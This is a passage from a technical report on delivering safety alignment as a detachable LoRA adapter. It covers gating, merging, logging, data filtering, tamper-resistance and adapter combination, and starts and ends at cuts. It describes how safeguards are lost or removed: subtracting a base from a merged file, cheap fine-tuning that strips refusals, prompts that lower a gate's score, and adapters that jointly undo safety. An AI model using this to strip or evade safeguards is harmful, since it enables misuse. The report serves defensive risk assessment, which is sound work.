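| CLEAR | 0.50 | 4.80 | 73.46 | 0.00 | 9.60 | 41.62 |

On Llama, CLEAR stopped almost as many attacks as ordinary LoRA and lost only 1.6 points in mathematics, compared with 8.3 for ordinary LoRA. On Gemma, it doubled the rate of wrong refusals, while ordinary LoRA slightly reduced it. The benefit may also depend on how heavily the publisher trains. In Mou and colleagues' experiments, ordinary LoRA refusal training barely changed the mathematics score of a closely related Llama model, but they used about 4,000 harmful prompts, while CLEAR's researchers used about 133,000. If B's adapter is lightly trained, a gate may have little damage to prevent.

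The gate's scores separate harmful from harmless prompts less sharply than its design suggests. On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one in about 96% of random pairs, but the average difference between the two groups was only 0.24. On the smallest Qwen model, the gate ordered 78% of pairs correctly and the difference was 0.09, yet attack success fell from 22.5% to 0.25%. Either the adapter was partly on for most prompts, including harmless ones, or applying it weakly was enough to produce a refusal. C therefore shouldn't take a middling score to mean that the alignment was switched off.

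A gate also gives the user some control over the alignment, because the wording of the prompt determines the score. *CLEAR* acknowledges that a harmful prompt with a low score can bypass the adapter. C would then have the right files and an active adapter, but the reply would still come from something close to the bare base. The model computes the score once, before the first word of the answer, so the score isn't corrected if the answer turns harmful later. The researchers tested the design against attacks that alter the model's activations directly, which a chatbot user can't do. Prompts written to lower the gate's score would be a more realistic test.

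The disentangled safety adapters from Apple's researchers adjust strength at a different point, where the system mixes their predictions for the next token with the base's:

probabilities = softmax(λz_base + (1 − λ)z_adapter)

Here z stands for the raw scores that each part gives to every possible token, and softmax turns the mixture into probabilities. The mixture uses only the base's scores at λ = 1 and only the adapter's at λ = 0. The modules don't change the base's computation, so a single run produces both sets of scores. Mixing predictions this way with LoRA would take two runs, one with the adapter and one without. CLEAR avoids the second full run by scaling the update instead.

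*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* compares two of these designs with LoRA on Zephyr-7B, the assistant with no explicit safety training. One design uses a small side network, and the other trains copies of the model's last two layers. In both, the system uses the adapter only if a classifier labels the prompt unsafe. MT-Bench and MMLU again measure general ability. Lower scores are safer on StrongREJECT, and higher scores are safer on JailbreakBench.

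| Model | MT-Bench | MMLU | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7.07 | 51.20 | 0.58 | 15 |
| With LoRA, always on | 6.37 | 45.99 | 0.04 | 66 |
| With side network and classifier | 6.89 | 48.69 | 0.04 | 74 |
| With copied layers and classifier | 7.07 | 50.15 | 0.11 | 55 |

The side network matched or beat LoRA on both safety tests and did less damage to general ability, but much of this result depended on the classifier. Without it, the side network at its best setting cut the StrongREJECT score by only 45% and kept 91% of the MT-Bench score, compared with 93% and 90% for LoRA. The researchers didn't give LoRA a classifier, and CLEAR's results on Llama suggest that a LoRA adapter with a similar switch might also have kept more of the model's ability.

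A mistake by this classifier is more serious than a low score from CLEAR's gate, because the switch is all or nothing. If the classifier labels a harmful prompt safe, λ becomes 1 and the prompt goes to Zephyr with no safety training. On a test of unsafe prompts, classifiers of the same design on four other base models ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one in 93% or 94% of pairs. The paper suggests changing λ gradually with the classifier's confidence. A C that uses any gate would also benefit from starting with a base that has some safety training, so that there is still some protection when the gate misses a harmful prompt.

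Both designs need extra engineering. A standard adapter request in vLLM contains a name, an ID number and a file path, but no strength setting, so C would have to write its own serving code. B would have to ship the gate with the adapter. For Llama 3 8B, CLEAR's gate adds about 2.1 million weights to an adapter of 3.4 million.

### Merging the adapter into the base

If C merges the adapter, no request can select the bare base and no start-up step can leave the adapter out, so whoever builds the merged file controls the alignment. C can still make mistakes during the build, such as using the wrong base or merging only some of the matrices, but it can test the result once and then deploy the same file everywhere. The merged model also runs slightly faster. But C gives up the small downloads, and must build and distribute a new full-size file for each product every time B issues a patch. C also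 can't turn the adapter off for comparison. Hugging Face notes that some adapter methods and some compressed bases don't support merging.

Hugging Face also lists among the disadvantages that users cannot unmerge the weights afterwards. That is true of its software, which no longer has the adapter as a separate object, but simple arithmetic can still separate the two. Take a base matrix with two rows and two columns, and a rank-1 adapter in which B is the column (0.1, −0.2), A is the row (0.3, 0.1) and α/r is 2:

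```
  base W₀          update 2BA         merged W
 0.5  −0.2         0.06   0.02       0.56  −0.18
 0.1   0.8        −0.12  −0.04      −0.02   0.76
```

Anyone with the public base can recover the update by subtracting the base from the merged matrix, entry by entry. The first entry is 0.56 − 0.5 = 0.06, and the other three are calculated the same way. The second row of the update is −2 times the first, so the update has rank 1 and can be written as the product of one column, (1, −2), and one row, (0.06, 0.02). These differ from the original B and A, but their product equals the original scaled update, so the model behaves identically. The merging function in PyTorch's training library requires the rank and α, but subtraction doesn't, because the merged weights already include the scaling.

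Real files store rounded numbers, so the recovery is approximate. If the merged file in the example kept only one decimal place, it would hold 0.6, −0.2, 0.0 and 0.8, and subtraction would give 0.1, 0, −0.1 and 0. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 is much finer, with steps of about 0.00012 near 0.02. An update smaller than half a step disappears from the merged model itself, so subtraction still recovers the change that the merged model contains. In a large matrix, the rounding errors scatter over thousands of directions while B's update occupies 16, so keeping only the 16 strongest directions removes most of the error. Rounding is also a reason for C to repeat the safety tests after merging.

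Anyone who has two of the base, the adapter and the merged model can work out the third. If A's base is public, someone who wants the model without its alignment can download the base, and subtracting it from the merged file also gives them B's adapter. If A's base is secret but B's adapter is public, subtracting the adapter from the merged file reveals A's weights, apart from rounding error. Merging therefore keeps people from leaving out the adapter by accident, but it doesn't stop them from separating it deliberately unless C keeps the merged file on its own servers.

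### What to record

If a user complains in March about an answer from January, C needs to know which base, which adapter and what strength produced it to investigate. Names aren't enough, because PEFT doesn't store an adapter's name in its files, so whoever loads the adapter can call it anything. When vLLM loads an adapter, it logs the name and file path but nothing about the contents.

A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, solves this problem because changing a single weight changes the hash. C should hash the adapter's settings file as well as its weights, because the settings include α. At rank 16, lowering α from 32 to 8 cuts the update to a quarter of its strength without changing the weights file. B should also publish the weights in the safetensors format, since Hugging Face warns that the older alternative has known security vulnerabilities.

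B should also publish the hash of the correct base, and C's start-up script should stop if the base it loads has a different hash. An adapter can load on any base whose matrices have the right names and shapes, so B's adapter for A's pretrained-only base would probably load on A's instruct model too, and on a later release with the same dimensions. PEFT's settings file has fields for the base's name and revision, but Hugging Face only recommends filling in the name, and the revision is blank in both of its examples. vLLM shows a "parent" model for each adapter, but this is either the base that the operator declared or, by default, the one already running, so it doesn't show which base B trained on.

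Apple tied each adapter to one version of its on-device model, which leaves no doubt about which base an adapter belongs to. A similar rule would require B to test and release a new adapter for each of A's updates. That extra work is reasonable for safety training, because refusals tested on one set of weights may not hold on another.

Some training methods make it harder to establish that an adapter matches its base. Hugging Face's LoRA guide explains that two optional methods, OLoRA and LoRA-GA, change the base's weights before training begins. An adapter trained that way is fitted to the altered base, not the file that A distributes. PEFT can convert OLoRA adapters into standard ones that work with the original base, and B should do this before publishing them.

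A hash shows that two files are the same but not who made them. B needs to sign the adapter with a private key to show who made it, so that C can check the signature with B's public key. The signature should cover a short statement listing the hashes of the adapter, its settings and the intended base, so that nobody can pair a genuine adapter with the wrong model unnoticed. C can then put these details in a bill of materials, which lists every component in the product with its version, supplier and hash. The rest of the record describes what happened while the server was running.

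| What to record | When | What it can reveal later |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of A's weights, tokenizer and prompt template | Every start | A base that B never tested |
| Hashes of the adapter's weights, its settings and any gate | Every start and every change of adapter | An old, altered or substituted adapter |
| Results of the signature checks | Every release | A file that didn't come from A or B |
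| Software versions and start-up options | Every start | A partly applied adapter, or a fault like Red Hat's |
| Results of the test with the adapter on and off | Every start | An adapter that loaded but had no effect |
| Request ID, time, adapter used, and strength or gate score | Every request | An answer from the bare base |

C has to set up per-request records deliberately. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* page lists both request logging and the setting that attaches an ID to each response as off by default. C can keep these records in a gateway if it uses one, but they should show the adapter that the server used, not just the one the customer requested.

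Even with a complete record, C may not be able to reproduce the answer word for word, because chatbots usually pick at random among the likely next tokens. Hugging Face advises anyone who needs the same output twice to set a random seed, the number that fixes those choices. C should save the seed with each request if it may later have to regenerate an answer.

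## Removing the adapter: what is lost and what the base can keep

If C's records show that an answer came from the base model without the adapter, C needs to know how that model behaves on its own. Removing an ordinary LoRA adapter restores A's model exactly, so none of B's safety training remains. How much safe behavior C loses depends on the safety training A had already given the base.

### What remains on each kind of base

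A pretrained-only base goes back to predicting text and has no refusals, but its rambling can make it look safer than it is. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) graded models with StrongREJECT, which scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 by whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. Mistral's pretrained 7B model scored 0.31 and the instruct version scored 0.64. After reading the outputs, the researchers concluded that the base probably scored lower because it follows instructions poorly. A rambling reply to a harmful question earns a low score, just as a refusal does. Rambling may also explain some of the 62% of answers from Llama's pretrained base that counted as safe in Wang and colleagues' tests.

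A pretrained model's rambling offers little protection. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions, which don't require a conversation, to measure what models without formal instruction training knew about biology related to bioweapons. Further training also removes most of the difference between pretrained and instruct bases. When Hossain and colleagues tampered with undefended models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, both kinds reached worst-case scores of 0.86 to 0.90.

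If the base is an instruct model, it still works as an assistant without the adapter, but it loses whatever safety B's training added to A's. That loss can be large. In Mou and colleagues' experiments, unloading the adapter would raise the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from under 1% back to about 18%. B should therefore publish safety results both with and without the adapter, so that C can tell how serious a silent failure would be.

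### What it costs to remove built-in alignment

A could instead train the refusals into its own weights and ship a single file. That would prevent anyone from leaving the refusals out by mistake, but someone with the file could still train them away. In *LoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70b*, Lermen and Rogers-Smith (2024) spent less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of the largest Llama 2 chat model to about 1% while keeping its general performance.

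Newer models have been no more resistant to tampering. Hossain and colleagues tampered with 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways. They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, because a badly damaged model is of little use to a criminal. Every model scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after at least one kind of tampering. Larger models were also vulnerable in more limited trials, where a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93.

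Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a model may withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, where each step adjusts the weights once, and still lose its safeguards within minutes at a cost of tens of dollars.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, examined GLM-5.3, a much more capable open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. With its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. Vonk (2026),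 in *Open weights, no brakes*, estimates that removing the restrictions costs about $1,200, but this figure comes from a personal blog and is best treated as approximate. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the results are consistent with what Hossain and colleagues found on other open models.

Most people who want a model without refusals can use one that someone else has already altered. By October 2026 the problem was familiar enough that CBS News published an explainer for general readers, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The following month, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models in July with labels such as "uncensored",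 meaning that someone had removed their safeguards. The publisher of one altered version of GLM-5.3 says the model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

That count measures labels, so it doesn't show how many people use the models or how well the removal worked. It would miss an altered model with no such label, and it leaves out ordinary pretrained-only bases, which have no refusals to remove and which companies such as Meta publish under their own names. Shipping a pretrained-only base with a separate alignment adapter is much like publishing one of those bases.

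### Whether it matters that the adapter comes off

These prices support the argument that a detachable adapter changes nothing. Leaving out a public model's adapter is free, and training refusals away costs from tens of dollars to about a thousand, which would not deter a criminal who can already afford to run the model. Once one person has paid, everyone else can download the result for free. On this view, A gains nothing by building the alignment in, and C may as well have the smaller files and faster patches of an adapter.

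The argument holds for determined misusers of a public base, but it ignores most of what can go wrong inside C's business.

| | Leaving out the adapter | Training refusals out of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | None | Tens of dollars to about $1,200 |
| Skill | Changing a setting | Fine-tuning a model, or finding an altered copy |
| How it can happen by accident | Missing file, wrong model name, inactive adapter | Fine-tuning on harmless data |
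| Files afterwards | A's original weights | Altered weights or a new adapter |
| How to reverse it | Load the adapter again | Go back to the original weights |

Adapters and built-in alignment differ most in how they can be lost by accident. A typing mistake can remove an adapter but not built-in alignment, though even innocent fine-tuning can weaken the latter. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.35 on StrongREJECT after training on harmless data, compared with 0.85 after malicious training. That damage is partial, and C would have to repeat its safety tests to find it. A missing adapter removes all of B's alignment at once, but C can detect it in seconds by comparing outputs with the adapter on and off. Built-in refusals are safer for a company that never fine-tunes its models, but the choice is less obvious for one that customises them every month.

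Casual misuse also weakens the argument. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, and the main worry is highly motivated attackers. A small obstacle may be enough to stop casual users. A curious employee who would never rent a graphics processor and assemble training data might well pick the base from a list of available models. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, similarly said in Stokel-Walker's article that determined criminals can strip out safeguards themselves, but that offering the stripped models to everyone is a further step.

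How much that obstacle helps depends on whether A's base is public. If it is popular and free to download, altered copies of the instruct version probably exist already, and a casual user can find one with a search. If A licenses the base privately to a few companies, there may be no altered copies, and built-in refusals would stop people who have the files but not the skill to change them.

Removing an adapter also leaves no altered file behind. In October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its publisher had advertised for offensive hacking. Casper and colleagues describe methods for working out from weights alone which model a file descends from. Neither takedowns nor these methods work against a missing adapter, because the file in use is A's genuine base, with the correct hash. C could load the adapter for an inspection and unload it afterwards. Only records from the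 running server would show whether the adapter was loaded, so a licence term against removing it is hard to enforce.

The adapter's detachability matters least for a public base in hostile hands and most for a private base inside an ordinary company. But A can't count on refusals of either kind to survive once an attacker has the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to plan for the full range of modified versions others might make, and to treat worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning as necessary before release. The bare base is the easiest of those versions to test. Yet Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

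### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the base

Removing the adapter can't expose knowledge the base never learned, which is the reason for filtering the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues ran the main test of this approach. They wanted an otherwise normal model with little knowledge of bioweapons. They used a language model to list telltale terms from 24,453 scientific documents, then flagged the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two of these terms.

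The researchers' strong filter discarded every flagged document. A weaker version did the same for most of the training, but in the last phase it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored about half of them. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered data and one with unfiltered data.

Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, and the classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model. Filtering a token takes the same computation regardless of the size of the model that will learn from it, so the share would be slightly lower for A's 8-billion-parameter base and much lower for a very large one. The bigger drawback is that A has to filter before pretraining, so if the base already exists, A would need to train a new one. B can't filter the pretraining data at all.

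To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for bioweapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did about as well as guessing in that format and showed no loss on general tests of knowledge and common sense.

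The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best defences added after pretraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites this result in its recommendations on open models. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either, which would matter to a company like C that customises its models.

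The resistance is less impressive when measured in money. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, or roughly $100 at rental prices of a few dollars an hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps isn't many, but argue that the real obstacle is finding good training text. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though their material is fairly harmless. Text with real weapons expertise might be much harder to collect, but nobody has established how much an attacker would need.

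#### Where filtering stops working

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. This is a practical problem for C if its chatbot can search the web, although the researchers note that someone with the same search tool could often find the information without the model.

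They found that circuit breaking, which trains the model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material, partly solved this problem. It made the filtered models much worse at using the supplied summaries, and combining it with filtering did best across most of the tests. Circuit breaking works by training LoRA adapters, so it could be part of what B sells. But removing the adapter would then restore the filtered model's ability to use harmful information supplied to it. Even with both defences, no model withstood hostile fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

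Filtering also seems to work on knowledge but not on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained after filtering out toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found them not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove, while a tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests needs no special knowledge. If they are right, A can use filtering to limit the base's knowledge of pathogens, but it will still need B's adapter or its own training to stop the chatbot from writing threats.

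The evidence is also narrow, because the tests covered one subject and used models that were small and, by current standards, lightly trained. Casper and colleagues report that another team found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, and that it has worked better for whole scientific fields than for niche topics. They consider it an open question whether a filter can separate subjects as closely related as attacking and defending computer systems, the kind of ability that made GLM-5.3 a concern. Developers of some biological models already rely on filtering. The training data for Evo 2, a genetic sequence model, excludes viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether the results from language models carry over to such systems.

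Some of A's customers, such as vaccine laboratories, may have good reasons to want the missing knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that developers of closed models could offer a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. A could license its base in the same way, but it would have to pay for two pretraining runs and keep the unfiltered weights secure.

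### Training the base to resist tampering

Another approach leaves the knowledge in and tries to make the model's safeguards hard to train away. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a method called TAR as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks used in the paper. When Hossain and colleagues later attacked the published TAR version of Llama 3 8B Instruct, its worst-case harmfulness score was only 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88, so it was still highly harmful. The defence had also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. O'Brien and colleagues had chosen not to compare against TAR because it was delicate and needed a lot of computation.

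Other methods did no better. Hossain and colleagues tested seven defences, including TAR, on three 8-billion-parameter models. With four of them, average harmfulness after malicious tampering stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10 and still failed to prevent most of the harm.

Early claims and later results differ partly because the attacks differed in strength. Against a deliberately weakened attack, a carefully tuned version of the Booster defence reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither Booster nor a version of TAR kept any of the three models below 0.82. Casper and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field, where developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of hostile training examples or more, but independent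 testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps.

Most of these methods would be of little use to A because they protect refusals already in the weights, and a pretrained-only base has none if the refusals are in B's adapter. A can instead make it harder to teach the base a dangerous subject, and the newest methods do this during pretraining.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the tokens in the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. This adds only about 2% to the number of training steps.

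They then measured how much medical text it took to make each model as good as an unfiltered one at predicting medical papers. The table gives the results in millions of tokens. Token filtering removes individual words instead of whole documents, and RMU is a method for making a finished model forget a subject.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Token filtering | Filtering and RMU | Filtering and suppression |
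|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression multiplied the necessary training by 20, and the advantage grew with model size. Predictions on ordinary text were almost unchanged. Performance on biology, the nearest subject that the researchers wanted to keep, fell somewhat more than with filtering alone. Suppression that began late in pretraining gave more resistance than suppression from the start, but in the 521-million-parameter model it also did more damage to biology and general knowledge.

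Two million tokens is still a tiny amount, about 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the largest model, and an attacker could process it very quickly. Surprisingly, the model with filtering alone caught up after 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 305 million. The most likely explanation is that the two teams measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked about specific facts. Glarou and Jaggi's results on medical exam questions fit this explanation, because the suppressed models still scored below the filtered ones at the end of the attack, well after they had caught up on prediction. A should therefore treat the factor of 20 as a promising comparison between methods, not as an estimate of how long an 8-billion-parameter base would resist an attack.

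### Making the base depend on a protected part

A could also try to ship a base that works only with something the user can't copy. Casper and colleagues survey three ways of doing this. Most of the research they review had other aims, such as protecting users' privacy or running large models on small devices, so there is little direct evidence on whether any of the three would prevent misuse.

In a split deployment, A would keep some of the model's layers on its own server and C would run the rest. The two halves have to communicate for every token, which slows each reply. Attackers may also be able to rebuild the missing layers from their inputs and outputs, or train a substitute that imitates them. Rebuilding a small hidden portion is easy in the small models researchers have studied, but nobody knows how the difficulty grows with the size of the model or the share of it that is hidden.

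Hardware locking ties the model to approved, secure chips. C and any customer who wanted to run the product on its own machines would have to buy those chips. Casper and colleagues doubt that the method would suit developers with few resources, and expect it to be useful only in niche applications.

The third method, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A would release an encrypted model and remain the only party able to prepare inputs for it, so every request would still pass through A. Existing systems can in practice handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but A's base has 8 billion, around a hundred times more than that.

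Keeping B's adapter on a server and designing the base to be useless without it may not stop an attacker from using the model. At rank 16 the adapter is only about 0.5% of the size of the base, and a hidden part that small may be easy to rebuild. If the base has only been pretrained, an attacker wouldn't need to rebuild the adapter, because any other assistant training would make the model usable.

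C can protect the adapter more simply by keeping both files on its own servers and selling access to the chatbot. Customers then can't remove the adapter, as long as C's gateway rejects requests for the bare base, but C's staff and anyone who steals the files still can. This option also rules out customers who need to run the model on their own machines, such as a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company. If C delivers both files to that hospital, the hospital's staff can run the base alone, and the only protection certain to remain is whatever A built into the base.

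## Swapping and combining adapters

When C removes the alignment adapter, the result is A's base, which A and B can both test in advance. When C loads some other adapter, the result may be a model that nobody has tested. A task adapter, trained for work such as reviewing contracts, can replace B's adapter. C can also load a task adapter together with B's, or keep using the old adapters after A releases a new version of the base. Each of these events changes one part of the same sum, which applies to every adapted matrix:

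W = W₀ + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

Here B₁A₁ is the alignment update, B₂A₂ is the task update, and s₁ and s₂ are their scaling constants (α/r in the LoRA formula). A swap removes the alignment update and keeps the task update. A new base version also changes W₀ and can alter every weight in the model.

### When a task adapter replaces the alignment adapter

vLLM applies only one adapter per prompt, so C can accidentally replace the alignment adapter. If a law firm's request specifies a contract-review adapter, the server applies that adapter instead of B's. If the base model has only been pretrained, any refusals must then come from the contract-review adapter.

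*You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much refusal such adapters supply. The team trained adapters for seven pretrained-only models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using questions and answers from eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry. They trained one version of each adapter on the field's data alone and another with safety examples mixed in. Averaged over three automatic judges, the attack success rate was 69.8% with the domain-only adapters and 1.4% with the mixed ones. The base models had no refusals for the domain-only adapters to remove, and the domain data taught them to answer questions without any examples of declining.

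Fine-tuning an instruct base can weaken its existing refusals, but the evidence on how much is less consistent. Hsu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca, a general set of about 50,000 instructions with no deliberately harmful examples, and the attack success rate rose from about 3% to 86.67%. After training on harmless dialogue summaries, it reached only 9.70%. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, Alpaca added about three percentage points. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports 25.23% for Llama 2 7B Chat trained on Alpaca with a lower learning rate and larger batches, which may explain part of the gap. The damage from a harmless dataset can therefore range from almost none to severe, and C can't predict it from a description of the data.

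Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, found the effect of harmless data so inconsistent that they added unsafe examples to get a reliable test. After training on 19,000 ordinary instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe ones, attack success rose from 2.69% to 60.58% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 2.50% to 48.85% on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. These results show how much a small share of unsafe examples can weaken a model's safety, though they don't describe ordinary domain data. Someone who downloads a finished adapter can't check whether 5% of its training data was unsafe.

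### When C loads both

C might try to avoid the swap by combining the two adapters into one file. There are two common ways of doing this, and only one of them gives the sum above. Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *LoRI*, describe the difference. Concatenation places the matrices side by side, so the combined file produces exactly B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Two rank-16 adapters become one rank-32 adapter of about 168 megabytes. Linear merging adds the B matrices together, adds the A matrices together, and then multiplies the totals:

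(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two terms belong to neither adapter, and they can change the result substantially. If each matrix were a single number, with B₁ = 2, A₁ = 3, B₂ = 1 and A₂ = −4, the true sum would be 6 − 4 = 2, but linear merging would give (2 + 1) × (3 − 4) = −3. Real adapters are large enough that the extra terms are often small, but C has no reason to accept them when concatenation avoids them.

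Even an exact sum of two safe updates can be unsafe, partly because refusal depends on a threshold. Suppose a model refuses whenever its score for refusing is higher than its score for answering, and on some harmful prompt the base model's refusal score leads by 2 points. Two task adapters each cut that lead by 1.2 points. Either one alone leaves a lead of 0.8, so both pass their tests. Together they cut the lead by 2.4, so the model answers. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) showed that adapters that each pass inspection can undermine a model's safety when loaded together.

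In a real model, the adapters' effects don't simply add up. B trained the alignment update in layer 20 on the inputs that the first 19 layers of A's model produce. A task adapter changes those layers too, so the alignment update receives inputs it wasn't trained on. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a case where merging adapters brought back reasoning text that the model would otherwise have kept out of its answers. The paper attributes this to conflicts in the final layers and argues that it undermines the assumption that adapters combine linearly.

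In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) added four public adapters, for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine, to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model's score on school-level word problems fell by 10.5 points, and its score on a programming test fell by 18.3. When they halved the strength of every adapter, the word-problem score returned almost to its original level and the programming score recovered about two thirds of its loss. Halving B's adapter may also weaken its refusals, so it makes more sense for C to scale down only the task adapters and leave B's at full strength.

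There is some evidence that conflict is uncommon between adapters chosen to suit the same input. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) proposes a system that picks 20 adapters for each input and merges them. The two adapters pushed the model's activations in opposing directions in only about 16% of the selected pairs, and performance on ordinary tasks stayed stable. But an alignment adapter and a task adapter have different purposes, and they may well pull in opposite directions on a harmful question about chemistry.

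Zhang and colleagues tested a combination closer to C's. Their safety adapter for Llama 3 8B refused 91.6% of harmful requests on its own, but merging ordinary LoRA adapters trained for different purposes made each less effective. They proposed fixing the A matrices at random values, which makes the updates almost independent, and training only a tenth of the entries in B. They warn that merging in a safety adapter may still not be enough for products that need strong guarantees, and recommend training the same adapter first on safety and then on the task. With ordinary LoRA, training on the task erased much of the safety training, but their version kept it.

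With that approach, C would lose one of the main advantages of separate files. Each task adapter would contain its own copy of the alignment, so when B fixed a weakness, someone would have to retrain every task adapter.

### Repairing a task adapter

If C has the task data, the best repair is to retrain the adapter on that data plus safety examples. In Arazzi and colleagues' comparison of methods, this cut attack success from 71.39% to 2.00%. But the publisher often keeps the data private, so C has only the finished adapter file. Researchers have proposed several ways to edit the file directly.

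Three of these methods need two full copies of the model, one aligned and one not. For each layer, they calculate the difference between the two copies' weights and treat the main directions of that difference as the safe ones. For many open models, the instruct version can serve as the aligned copy and the pretrained version as the unaligned one.

Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues published in 2024, projects the task adapter's update onto those directions. For each layer, it multiplies the update ΔW by VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. This mostly keeps the part of the update that lies along V's strongest directions. It then measures the cosine similarity between the original and projected updates, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, the projected update replaces the original. Hsu and colleagues got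 a good balance between safety and task performance by changing about 11% of the layers on Llama 2, but needed up to 35% on Llama 3. Changing more layers did more harm to task performance. *SafeMERGE* (2025) describes trying thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 to suit different models, so C can't simply copy a threshold.

SPLoRA, from Ao and colleagues, measures the distance between the adapter's update in each layer and that update's projection, then deletes the updates in the ten layers where the distance is largest. In one test on Llama 2, attack success was 6.92% with ten layers removed and 8.62% with twenty. Task scores barely changed, and the smaller adapter ran about 12.5% faster. On a Gemma model trained with 100 harmful examples among 1,000 dialogue summaries, however, SPLoRA only reduced attack success from 70.46% to 25.64%, compared with 9.26% for the original model.

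CSULoRA avoids the choice between keeping and deleting. It finds the main input directions and output directions of V, then splits the adapter's update into four blocks according to whether each part lies within both sets, one of them, or neither. The block within both sets stays as it is. Each of the others shrinks by a factor

γ = 1 / (1 + E_block / E_ref)

where E is the sum of the squared weights in a block, and E_ref is the E of the fully aligned block plus 5% of the total. Suppose the aligned block has 10 units, the two mixed blocks have 10 each, and the remaining block has 70. Then E_ref is 15, the mixed blocks keep 60% of their strength, and the last block keeps about 18%. Finally, the method compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank. On Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' Llama model, this cost 3.8 points of instruction-following ability out of the 9.4 that the adapter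 had added. On Gemma the score rose slightly.

#### What happened when others tested them

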